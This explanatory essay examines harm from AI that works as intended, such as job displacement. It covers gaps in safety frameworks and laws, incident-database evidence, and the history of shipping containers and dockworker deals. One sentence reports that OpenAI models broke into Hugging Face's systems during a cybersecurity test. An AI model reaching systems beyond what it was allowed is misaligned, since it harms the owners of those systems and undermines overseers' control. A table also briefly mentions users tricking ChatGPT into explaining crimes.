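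The 18 categories include most of the ones that describe harm from AI working as intended, such as unfair distribution of AI's benefits, rising inequality and worse jobs, devaluation of human effort, and environmental damage.

The study also graded how firmly the text commits OpenAI to each action, on a scale from "allow" to "demand". It rated testing for inequality and job quality as "allow", meaning OpenAI can choose whether to do it. It rated even testing for biological weapons as only "request", one step below "demand". The chief executive can make decisions without OpenAI's internal safety advisory group and can reject its recommendations, although the board may reverse those decisions afterwards.

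The figure of 21 out of 24 is less damning than it looks, because it counts the welfare of AI systems equally with weapons that could kill thousands. A catalogue with ten categories for weapons and one for the economy would have produced a very different fraction. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they read one version of one company's policy, and that OpenAI tests its models for other problems, such as bias and false statements, outside the framework. They also rely on a May 2024 announcement to describe Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as co-leading the board committee that oversees his decisions, but he left the committee that September. None of this changes their finding on jobs, which readers can check against OpenAI's short list of priorities.

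### Why Google DeepMind set structural risks aside

The omission is at least partly deliberate. In their paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but plan only for the first two. They expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to deal with most mistakes. They leave out structural risks because the group is very large and each risk tends to need its own remedy. They also consider developers badly placed to supply these remedies, which often require new norms or institutions.

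Both reasons are fair when the harm is a million lost jobs. If Google DeepMind declined to sell the flawless model, a competitor would probably sell a similar one, and training the model further would not give the workers an income.

The argument is weaker for harms that one company could avoid by itself. A developer that charges by the hour for its companion app could switch to a flat monthly fee without waiting for any new institution. The harm to its customers comes from the app working as intended, but it is not structural, except to the extent that competitors would take the heaviest users. A safety plan limited to misuse and misalignment leaves out this harm too, and the difficulty of building institutions does not explain the omission.

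### What the law adds

Governments can create institutions, so one might expect their rules to cover more harms, and on paper the EU Code does. Every developer that follows it must assess four risks in its most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, EU law's term for large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and from concentrated power. A developer could reasonably count mass displacement as a systemic risk.

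But the developer draws up the list and sets the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It would have to decide that its best-selling product threatens society because of its popularity. The European Commission can challenge such decisions. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Fining a developer for failing to foresee job losses would still need a bold reading of the Act, which mainly addresses other risks.

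The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps an employer decide which of its 400 clerks to dismiss, and attaches duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. If a system instead makes all 400 clerks unnecessary, these duties don't arise, because the employer doesn't have to choose which ones to dismiss.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

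In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, though OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the two documents to define catastrophic risk differently, and they seem to. The newer one covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Its financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than the older one, but it counts only property damage instead of economic damage in general. Mass job losses are therefore harder to count under the newer definition, because lost wages are not property damage and a million dismissals are not a single incident.

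### What "as intended" means in the White House accord

Under the Joint Commitment, each company sets up controls over its models, has an internal team check those controls, hires an outside auditor to check them again, and sends the reports to an independent committee of its board.

A reader might take the accord as a promise that AI models will behave as intended. The phrase "operating as intended" does appear in the passages that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes, once for the internal team and once for the auditor. Both times it describes the controls. As for the models, the companies undertake to monitor their capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to make sure that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". (Duball, in *White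 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes this as "in intended ways", which reverses the meaning and is almost certainly a slip.)

An auditor who asks whether a company's controls work can examine only the controls it has. If the company has none for job losses, the auditor can issue a clean report no matter how many people its models displace. The words "areas like" allow a company to add such a control, but nothing in the four layers requires one. In *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* ("How to avoid unequal gains and risks in the age of AI"), Boston University researchers Wang and Wu (2026) criticise the accord for leaving out employment and the distribution of income.

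That omission is striking given the meeting's purpose. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, say it was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, while communities in both Republican and Democratic areas were fighting new data centres. A data centre uses its neighbours' electricity and land even when everything in it works, and the four layers contain no control for that either.

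Even on cybersecurity and weapons, the accord has little force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Under the first deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

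### Plenty of attention, few duties

People in AI safety have considered these harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, devotes one of its three risk categories to them. This category, systemic risks, covers effects on labour markets and threats to human autonomy. The other two are misuse, which covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons, and malfunctions, which covers unreliable systems and loss of control.

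The report's discussions of labour markets and autonomy cover harms that don't require a system to malfunction. On labour markets, it describes how some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect lower employment and wages. When the report came out in February, early evidence showed no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. On autonomy, the report discusses weaker critical thinking and the small share of companion-app users who become lonelier.

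Coverage of systemic risks has narrowed a little. The first edition, in 2025, listed six, including market concentration, environmental damage and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. The 2026 edition, which concentrates on newer risks at the frontier of AI, lists two. Still, both editions include labour markets. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety published in May 2025, also discusses how AI affects society after it is released.

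OpenAI has a test of professional work, and Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that tracks which tasks people give its models. Anthropic also sets out its ideas on job losses in an Economic Policy Framework, which is separate from its safety policy.

These efforts don't trigger any required response. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards before release, reviewed by a designated group, if the company finds that a model has reached the "High" level in biology. But if it finds that a model matches professionals across 44 occupations, it can simply publish the score, which also helps advertise the model. The International AI Safety Report cannot fill this gap because it is meant to inform governments and makes no policy recommendations.

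The duties on weapons and cyberattacks are themselves weak, which narrows the contrast. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The European and Californian rules are exceptions because they have legal force. Still, for most of the dangers in the table, though not for displacement, a company has at least written down a threshold and a response, and outsiders can criticise it for ignoring them.

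Such a rule would be awkward to write using the existing method, because frontier safety frameworks mostly rely on tests of what a model can do, which a company can run before release. A test can show that a model handles complaints as well as a clerk does, but not whether a retailer will use it to dismiss 400 clerks or to let them answer twice as many complaints. That depends on wages, competitors and how many customers complain. Evidence of this harm would have to come from what buyers do with the model after release.

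Employers do have some duties. An American retailer that closes a call centre with 400 staff must generally give them 60 days' notice, whether the cause is AI or a fall in sales. But each employer is responsible only for its own dismissals. If 20,000 employers each dismiss 50 people, a million people lose their jobs, but each employer sees only its own 50 dismissals. The AI developer's usage records would come closer to showing the whole pattern, but none of the five documents clearly requires the developer to look for it.

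## How much recorded AI harm involves no malfunction?

Since no rule clearly requires developers to look for harm from working systems, most public evidence comes from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, collects these reports and groups them by event. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses. In a random sample of 200, the AI failed in a little under half. Many of the others involved people who meant to do harm, and it is unclear how often a working system did harm that nobody wanted.

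### Six ways AI does harm

The sample comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) by Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She drew on more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied closely, each with a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. She found six mechanisms, which the last column below matches to malfunction, misuse and intended operation.

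| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that turn photographs of women into fake nudes | Intended operation |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's wishes | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings | Misuse |
| Attack | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Users trick ChatGPT into explaining how to commit crimes | Misuse, and partly malfunction |
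| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | Police arrest the wrong person after a false facial recognition match | Malfunction |
| Failure of human oversight | The person checking the system doesn't correct it | Examiners accept software's implausible claims of cheating in an English test | Usually malfunction |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where it is used | Scheduling software gives baristas unpredictable hours | Intended operation |

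The original cases were not a random selection, so Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against 200 incidents drawn at random. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism, though an incident could have several mechanisms. The other 111 had no recorded AI failure.

In 48 incidents someone meant harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built the system for that purpose or a user had misused it. For example, a fake nude image is harm from intended operation if it comes from an app sold for making such images, but misuse if it comes from a general image generator whose developer forbids them. Depending on how those 48 incidents are classified, the share of incidents with harm from intended operation could change by up to 24 percentage points.

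Integration harm is the closest category for the retailer's clerks, but it doesn't fit exactly. Hoffmann defines it as an unintended side effect, and the clerks' lost wages are part of the saving the retailer paid for. Harm by design doesn't fit either, because nobody built the customer-service system to hurt clerks. Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a matter of degree and treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, so the clerks' losses would probably count as integration harm. She suspects the database underrepresents this category because it is less spectacular than misuse.

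An incident classed as a malfunction can also include harm from a system working as intended. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. A lawsuit revealed errors in how the software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which had produced wrong results for more than 19% of recipients. Hoffmann classes this as an AI failure, but if other recipients lost hours because the formula worked as written, some of the harm came from intended operation.

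Failures of human oversight can also mix harm from malfunction with harm from AI working as intended. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, scores each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its developer says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require prescribers to consult it, and in some of them the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the score, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medication. An accurate score could have the same effect, because doctors would still be afraid to overrule it.

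### Did the Starbucks and Chicago systems work?

Starbucks used software to assign shifts based on how many customers it expected in each store. Schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied so much that workers could not plan their lives or count on a steady income. The software was working as intended, matching staff to customers to save money.

Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks wanted to cause hardship. Still, some of the hardship was part of the saving, because a company that pays people only for busy hours saves the wages they lose when business is slow. The short notice of shifts was closer to a side effect. After *The New York Times* described the problem in 2014, Starbucks promised to post schedules at least a week ahead. In an experiment that Joan Williams and colleagues published in 2018, Gap stores with steadier schedules sold about 7% more than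 comparison stores, so employers may not have to give up much to treat workers better.

The Chicago case is harder to classify. In 2016 the city's police began rolling out ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire so that officers can reach shootings quickly. It came to account for about 70 dispatches a day, and officers looking for the source of a suspected gunshot can't answer other calls. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used the system's gradual spread across police districts to measure its effect on the response to 911 calls. Dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers, officers arrived 13% later, and they were less likely to make an arrest.

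Whether ShotSpotter worked as intended depends partly on what sound its microphones picked up. VerBruggen (2025), in a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that few alerts are demonstrably wrong, but that police often find no evidence of a shooting. The system malfunctioned if a firework set off the alert, but not if someone fired a gun and left no trace. Officers who find no evidence often cannot tell which happened.

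Even a perfect detector would have caused some delay, because real gunshots also take up officers' time. The delay is therefore harm from intended operation, plus an unknown amount caused by malfunction. Research described by the US National Institute of Justice found that ShotSpotter gets police to gunfire faster, a benefit that has to be weighed against the delay. The city could have reduced the delay without changing the software, by hiring more officers or giving unconfirmed alerts a lower priority. The city stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

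### Harm to people who never used the system

Technical failure plays a smaller part in harm from generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two of the researchers recorded what contributed to the harm in each incident. They traced 301 incidents to how people used the AI and 118 to how developers had built and tested it, including cases of "hallucination", where a model presents false information as fact. An incident could count in both groups.

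In 198 of the 301 incidents, a malicious person misused AI for purposes such as fraud or fake pornography. Another 80 involved AI that people did not know about or did not want, including disputes over companies that used AI images in place of human artists' work. In these incidents, the AI was often closer to working as intended. Developers' handling of data was a factor in 86 incidents, many of which involved collecting text and pictures from the internet without permission. Li and colleagues call all of these "failure modes", but a developer that copies millions of pictures to train a model has usually done what it intended.

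Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the victim was usually the user. They argue that users have less reason to be careful when they get the benefits and outsiders suffer the harm. The retailer and its clerks are in a similar position to these users.

This finding is about who gets hurt, so it is limited evidence about whether the AI worked as intended, especially because many of the outsiders were victims of deepfakes, which are usually misuse. Only one of the 499 incidents involves job loss.

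### The case that broken AI is the neglected problem

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that people who discuss AI policy too readily assume that AI works. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of those accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority continued its facial recognition programme after a test in which the system reportedly got every result wrong. Yet a review of AI ethics guidelines found that few considered that AI might not work as advertised.

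Anyone who assumes that an AI product works gives up the easier case against it. A product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market, and tests can often show that it doesn't work. If the product does work, people have to weigh its benefits against its harms, and they may never agree.

Job losses can also result partly from malfunction, as when a company dismisses people because it wrongly believes that AI can do their work. Customers suffer too, and the company may not save money. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, after the staff's union said that calls were increasing.

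Raji and colleagues document many ways AI fails, but their sample cannot be used to estimate what share of AI harm comes from malfunction. They wanted to classify kinds of failure, so they started with more than 800 cases and kept 283 in which the technology had failed.

AI has also improved a great deal since 2022. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, found that the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused deliberately rose each year. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in which malicious people used AI had increased eightfold since 2022. Better image and voice generators make more convincing forgeries, so technical progress has raised the share of recorded harm from misuse more clearly than the share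 from AI working as intended.

The number of failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If incidents doubled from 500 to 1,000 while the share due to failure fell from 40% to 30%, failures would rise from 200 to 300. Recent incidents still include many failures. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. One group of 19 consists mainly of errors in court filings, official documents and journalism, and another group of 18 involves robots, vehicles and other machines.

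Greater capability has also made some malfunctions more serious. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a weaker model could not have done this. Raji and colleagues had earlier called the fear of humans losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature".

Other parts of their argument have held up better. They point out that some tasks are impossible, such as judging people's character from their faces, and a more powerful model won't change that. Many of the harms in Hoffmann's study came from specialised systems, which frontier safety frameworks don't cover. Those frameworks also have no threshold for a model that is merely bad at deciding who should get benefits. They neglect both ordinary malfunction and harm from intended operation, so attention to one need not reduce attention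 to the other.

### What incident counts leave out

Even a much larger database could not show which kind of harm is more common, because a harm is counted as an incident only if there is an identifiable event and, usually, a news report. AIAAIC specifies that the event must be "sudden". Hoffmann leaves out harms that rarely appear as separate incidents, such as AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

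Newspapers might run the retailer's $900 refund for a kettle as an amusing story, and the local paper might cover the dismissal of 400 clerks. But the resulting fall in other clerks' wages is not a single event that a newspaper would report, even if thousands of people lose money.

An automatic classification of 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database site attributes 253 to a lack of capability or robustness. At most 40 fall under two other headings combined, one for social, economic and environmental harm and the other for problems such as overreliance on AI. Of the 148 incidents in the more recent batch, Atherton groups only five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms.

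Two of those five cases are about jobs. In one, Meta's AI-assisted layoffs allegedly fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. In the other, a New York hospital allegedly used software to replace nurses despite safeguards in their contract. Both involve an alleged breach of rules or promises. A company that replaces its staff lawfully is less likely to attract a lawsuit, a union complaint or a reporter.

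The numbers also depend on where people look for incidents. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton says he searched Kosovo's local news for older cases after noticing fake videos around an election, and he warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OECD's monitor (2025) lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It uses a broader definition and collects cases from the news automatically.

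*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethics incidents, found that the organisations that develop and use AI rarely report incidents themselves. It also traced many incidents to organisations' decisions and failures to comply with the law, causes that a search for technical faults could miss.

Counting incidents gives very different harms equal weight. The database has one entry for a machine that skipped graduates' names at an Arizona ceremony and one for a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved. Ranking incidents by severity would help, but people disagree about severity. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level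 expected by chance.

Finding slow and widespread losses requires a different method. A Chicago resident who waited too long for the police could not have known that the nearest officers were responding to a microphone alert across town. No collection of news reports would have revealed the delay. Topper and Ferrazares found it by comparing response times across districts as the microphone system spread.

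## What happened when the shipping container succeeded?

Slow, widespread losses are easier to measure in hindsight, and historians and economists have had decades to study those that followed the shipping container. The best-known history is *The Box* (2006) by Marc Levinson, an economist and historian. Containers moved goods cheaply from door to door, as their promoters intended, but ports then needed far fewer dockworkers.

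### Loading a ship by hand

Before containers, most manufactured goods travelled as loose sacks, barrels, crates and bales, known as break-bulk cargo. Lorries brought them to a shed on the pier, where dockers stacked them. When the ship was ready, the dockers piled the goods onto a sling or pallet, a winch lifted the load into the hold, and a second team stowed each piece by hand so it would not shift at sea. Dockers at the destination port did all this in reverse.

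In 1954 a government-sponsored study, described in the Manhattan Institute's magazine City Journal, followed the ship *Warrior* from Brooklyn to Bremerhaven in Germany. The cargo reached the pier in about 1,000 separate shipments, some of them a month before the ship sailed. Loading took six days, the crossing ten and unloading four, so the ship spent half its time tied up. Handling the cargo in the two ports made up 37% of the cost of moving it from origin to final destination.

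Loose cargo was also easy to steal. The joke on the New York piers was that dockers earned "twenty dollars a day and all the Scotch you could carry home".

### What the container changed

On 26 April 1956 a converted tanker called the *Ideal-X* left Newark for Houston with 58 containers on its deck. It belonged to Malcom McLean, who had made his money in trucking and wanted to avoid congested highways. Levinson told Postrel in *The Container That Changed the World* that McLean understood customers don't care whether their goods go by land or sea as long as they arrive cheaply and on time.

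With containers, a factory packs its goods into a steel box and seals it. A lorry or train takes the box to the port, a crane lifts it onto the ship, another crane lifts it off at the far end, and the customer opens it. This removes as many as a dozen handlings, most of them previously done by dockers.

The first crane built for containers began operating in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what a gang of dockers averaged. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) gives figures for the changes that followed in Britain and Europe. Between 1965 and 1970–71, the cargo moved per hour of dock labour rose from 1.7 tons to 30. Insurance on the route between Europe and Australia fell from 24 pence a ton to 4 because less cargo was stolen or damaged, and the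 journey time fell from 70 days to 34.

The most quoted figures about containers are from 1956, when loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton and loading the *Ideal-X* cost 15.8 cents a ton. An article quoted by Hicks, in *Innovations in transportation*, takes both figures from *The Box*. They imply a fall of 97%, but the lower figure was an estimate by McLean's own staff for a single ship. Both figures cover only loading, not the voyage, the journey inland or the price of the new equipment.

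Shipping as a whole could not have become 97% cheaper, because loading was only part of the bill. Bernhofen and colleagues cite an estimate of what it cost, before containers, to send a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France. Port costs were 49% of the total and the ocean crossing was 24%, so even free ports would only have halved the price. The economist David Hummels found that each doubling of container use lowered shipping costs by a little over 13%. He also found that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, when expensive oil cancelled out much of the saving.

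### Why it took decades

For ten years containers were mainly an American business. Shipping lines chose sizes to suit their own cargo, so one company's containers often didn't fit another's ships or cranes. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board settled on containers 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and refused construction subsidies for container ships designed for other sizes. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the same lengths in 1964, along with some smaller European ones, and agreed on strength and lifting standards in 1965. Regular container services across the Atlantic began in 1966.

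Container ships also needed deep water, long straight quays and acres of open ground, while old ports had narrow piers with little room for stacking containers. In 1955 New Jersey's governor announced a new port at Elizabeth, next to Newark, and it was eventually laid out for container ships. New Jersey's share of the harbour's cargo rose from 9% in 1956 to almost two-thirds in 1970.

The Vietnam War also helped containers spread. McLean persuaded a sceptical US military to ship supplies in containers, and by 1970 half of its cargo on critical routes travelled in them. His ships came back across the Pacific with empty containers, which Levinson thinks encouraged Asian exporters to start filling them.

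Freight regulation held containers back on land. For decades, federal regulators controlled what American railways and lorry firms charged, and rates usually depended on what was in the container. Congress loosened the rules for both in 1980, and a 1984 law gave shipping lines more freedom to sign contracts with customers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes*, from February 1984, describes one result: a manufacturer near New York might now find it cheaper to send goods bound for Asia across the country by train and load them onto a ship on the Pacific coast. New York's port officials said they had lost the trade between Asia and the Midwest.

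By then, 122 of the 157 countries that Bernhofen and colleagues studied had begun to use containers. The other 35 still had not by 1990.

### How much trade containers created

World trade grew from $450 billion in the early 1960s to $3.4 trillion in 1990, adjusted for inflation. Levinson wrote in *The Box* that nobody could quantify how much containers mattered to the world economy. Bernhofen and colleagues tried to estimate their effect using data on trade in about 500 kinds of product between 1962 and 1990.

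They recorded the year in which each country first handled containers at a seaport or railway terminal. A pair of countries counted as containerised once both had started. They also used a 1968 study by German engineers that sorted products by whether they would fit in a container. In simplified form, they estimated:

Δln *x* = *β*<sub>1</sub>Δ*cont* + *β*<sub>2</sub>(Δ*cont* × *prod*) + other factors

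Here *x* is the trade in one product between two countries, Δ is the change over about five years, *cont* switches from 0 to 1 when both countries have containers, and *prod* is 1 for products that fit in them. The other factors include trade agreements and anything that affected all of one country's trade, or all trade in one product, in a given period.

For trade among 22 rich countries, the estimates of *β*<sub>1</sub> over three successive five-year periods were 0.987, 0.842 and 0.766, which add up to 2.595. Since *e*<sup>2.595</sup> is about 13.4, trade grew to about 13.4 times its earlier level over 15 years, an increase of 1,240%. The same method gives an increase of 68% for a free-trade agreement. The estimate of *β*<sub>2</sub> was only 0.161, so products that fitted in containers gained a further 17.4% over those that didn't.

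The 1,240% figure is hard to accept as the effect of containers. It exceeds the growth of world trade because the method gives tiny and huge flows of goods the same weight. The median flow was worth only $78,000 a year. A more serious problem is that *β*<sub>1</sub> measures growth in products that did not fit in containers. Bernhofen and colleagues think those products benefited from the better ports and railways that arrived at the same time. But countries may also have bought container cranes because their trade was already growing. When all 157 countries are included, trade between the adopters was growing faster even before they adopted containers.

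The 17.4% estimate is more reliable because trade in the two kinds of product had been growing at similar rates before containers arrived. It probably understates the total effect, since it leaves out any benefit that both kinds shared. Containers almost certainly increased trade by a lot, though how much is still uncertain.

### What the old ports lost

The port of New York and New Jersey had 35,000 longshoremen in the 1950s, according to Capital & Main, and 3,700 in 2020. Containers did not cause all of that fall. Time magazine reported 24,000 in New York in 1965, before container services to Europe had begun, and the authorities had been removing surplus casual workers from the register since 1953.

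The work also moved across the harbour. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, days worked on the docks fell by 90% in Manhattan and 60% in Brooklyn, but rose by 30% in New Jersey. The increase did little for Brooklyn dockworkers who couldn't get jobs in New Jersey.

London had well over 20,000 registered dockers in the mid-1960s and only a few thousand by the mid-1980s. The port authority moved its container trade to Tilbury, about 25 miles downriver, and between 1967 and 1981 shut every enclosed dock nearer the city. Liverpool went from more than 10,000 dockers in the late 1960s to about 1,000 in 1989. Meanwhile, Felixstowe, a small port on the east coast, became Britain's largest container port. *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (LSE Business Review, 2017) describes dock employment across Britain as having "collapsed".

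Factories left as well. Many had stayed in crowded, expensive cities because getting goods to a ship from anywhere else was costly. They no longer had to stay once they could fill a container inland and send it straight to the quay. In *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006), Levinson calls containers a major contributor to the collapse of the city's industrial base between 1967 and 1975. New York lost roughly a third of its manufacturing jobs over about the same period. Motorways, rents and taxes were also driving factories out, so nobody can say exactly how many of those jobs would have survived without containers.

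New York City tried to keep its shipping by spending heavily on new piers in the 1950s and 1960s, although by its own 1963 estimate, handling general cargo cost $10 a ton there and $5 in Baltimore.

### The West Coast sells its work rules

In the late 1950s, the dockers' union on the Pacific coast decided that it could delay machines but not stop them, so it sought compensation for accepting them. Harry Bridges, who led the union (now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union), signed a deal with the employers on 18 October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the terms.

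The union gave up rules that had kept men employed. Employers could now use labour-saving machinery and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". Dockers could no longer insist on handling the same cargo twice, as they had when goods arrived already stacked on a pallet. The old weight limit on sling loads applied only where the work was done as before. The basic gang on a ship became eight or nine men, with four more if they had to load cargo by hand. If the union and employers disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until the dispute was settled.

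The union kept some protection against overwork. The agreement prohibited "speed-up", but defined it as an onerous load on the individual man, so employers could use machines to move more cargo per hour. Men could stop work over a real danger, and the union promised that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick".

In return, the employers put $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of the fund guaranteed the men's weekly pay if machines reduced their hours, but not if a slump in trade did. The rest paid for benefits such as early retirement, and a man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. If the men stopped work in breach of the deal, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, a full day's share of the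 annual $5 million.

The industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, so the fund received about one dollar for every seven saved. Much of the saving came from smaller gangs and bigger loads, because containers were still rare on the Pacific. Cargo also grew so much that the employers never had to pay the wage guarantee. In 1966 the fully registered men shared the unused money, receiving about $1,200 each.

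Only "present fully registered" men qualified for the fund. These were the A men, who belonged to the union and had first choice of jobs. B men, who were partly registered and worked when the A list ran out, got ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but nothing from the fund. Casual workers, who were hired after the B men, got nothing from it either, and neither did people who might have become dockers in 1970 if the old gangs had survived. The union had given up those future jobs, along with its members' own, in exchange for the fund, and the people who would have held them had no vote.

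The A men's opinions of the deal changed over time. In 1971 the union began a strike that lasted more than four months, partly over who should pack and unpack containers. According to Air Freight News, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in 1979 that the men's setback had been temporary and that machines had made the work easier. He was judging a plan he had helped to make in the 1960 talks, but the men who stayed have prospered. Full-time registered workers on the West Coast now average almost $233,000 a year, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Unparalleled Wages & Benefits for West Coast Waterfront Workers*. A qualifying A-class docker who can't find a full week's work, because of technology or for any other reason, still gets 40 hours' pay.

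### Guaranteed pay on the East Coast

The Atlantic dockers belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which fought for longer. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that outsiders had packed. In November 1960 arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of containerised cargo into a fund for the dockers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology: North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934–71* (1972).

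The size of the gangs was harder to settle. New York's standard gang was 20 men, and in 1962 the employers wanted gangs of 8 to 16. After strikes in 1962–63, 1964 and 1965, the union accepted 18 men from April 1966 and 17 from October 1967. In exchange, its members got a guaranteed annual income.

In New York the guarantee was at first 1,600 hours' pay a year. After a two-month strike in 1968–69 it rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week. A man qualified if he had been paid for at least 700 hours in the previous year. At $4 an hour, about the New York rate in 1969, the full guarantee was $8,320. A man who found only 1,200 hours of work earned $4,800, and the employers made up the remaining $3,520, less any holiday pay or unemployment benefit. He lost eight hours' pay from the guarantee for each day he refused work or failed to turn up.

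At that rate, 1,000 men with no work would have cost the employers about $8.3 million a year, plus benefits. Time's *More pay for little or no work?* describes how the men reported to a hiring hall at 7:30 in the morning and put a plastic card into a computer. By nine the "unlucky ones" had gone to work, and the rest could go home to watch television or work a second job.

By 1984 the guarantee ranged from 2,080 hours in New York to nothing in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Employers complained that they were paying men they no longer needed while cheaper ports took their customers. Twelve shipping lines had left Boston since 1980. The guarantee may have driven some of them away, but the head of Boston's employers' association pointed out that ships had become so large that it made sense to stop at only one or two big ports.

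East Coast dockers also protected themselves better than they protected their successors. In Boston, men hired after 1 October 1968 did not qualify for the guarantee. In 1969 the union won the right to pack and unpack mixed containers that started or ended their journey within 50 miles of the port, but such containers made up only a fifth of New York's container traffic.

### The 2024 strike

After 1977, the ILA did not call another coastwide strike until 1 October 2024, when about 45,000 dockers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They wanted higher pay and a ban on machines that would replace them. The strike ended after three days with an agreement on wages, and the two sides settled the remaining issues, including automation, in January 2025.

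The six-year contract runs until September 2030 and raises wages by 62%. *Done Deal* (Schuler, 2025) reports that nearly 99% of voting members approved it. Employers may not install fully automated cranes, and they must hire one docker for each semi-automated crane they add. The International Longshoremen's Association calls this "full protection against automation". This overstates the protection, since a port can still replace older machines with ones that need less labour per container.

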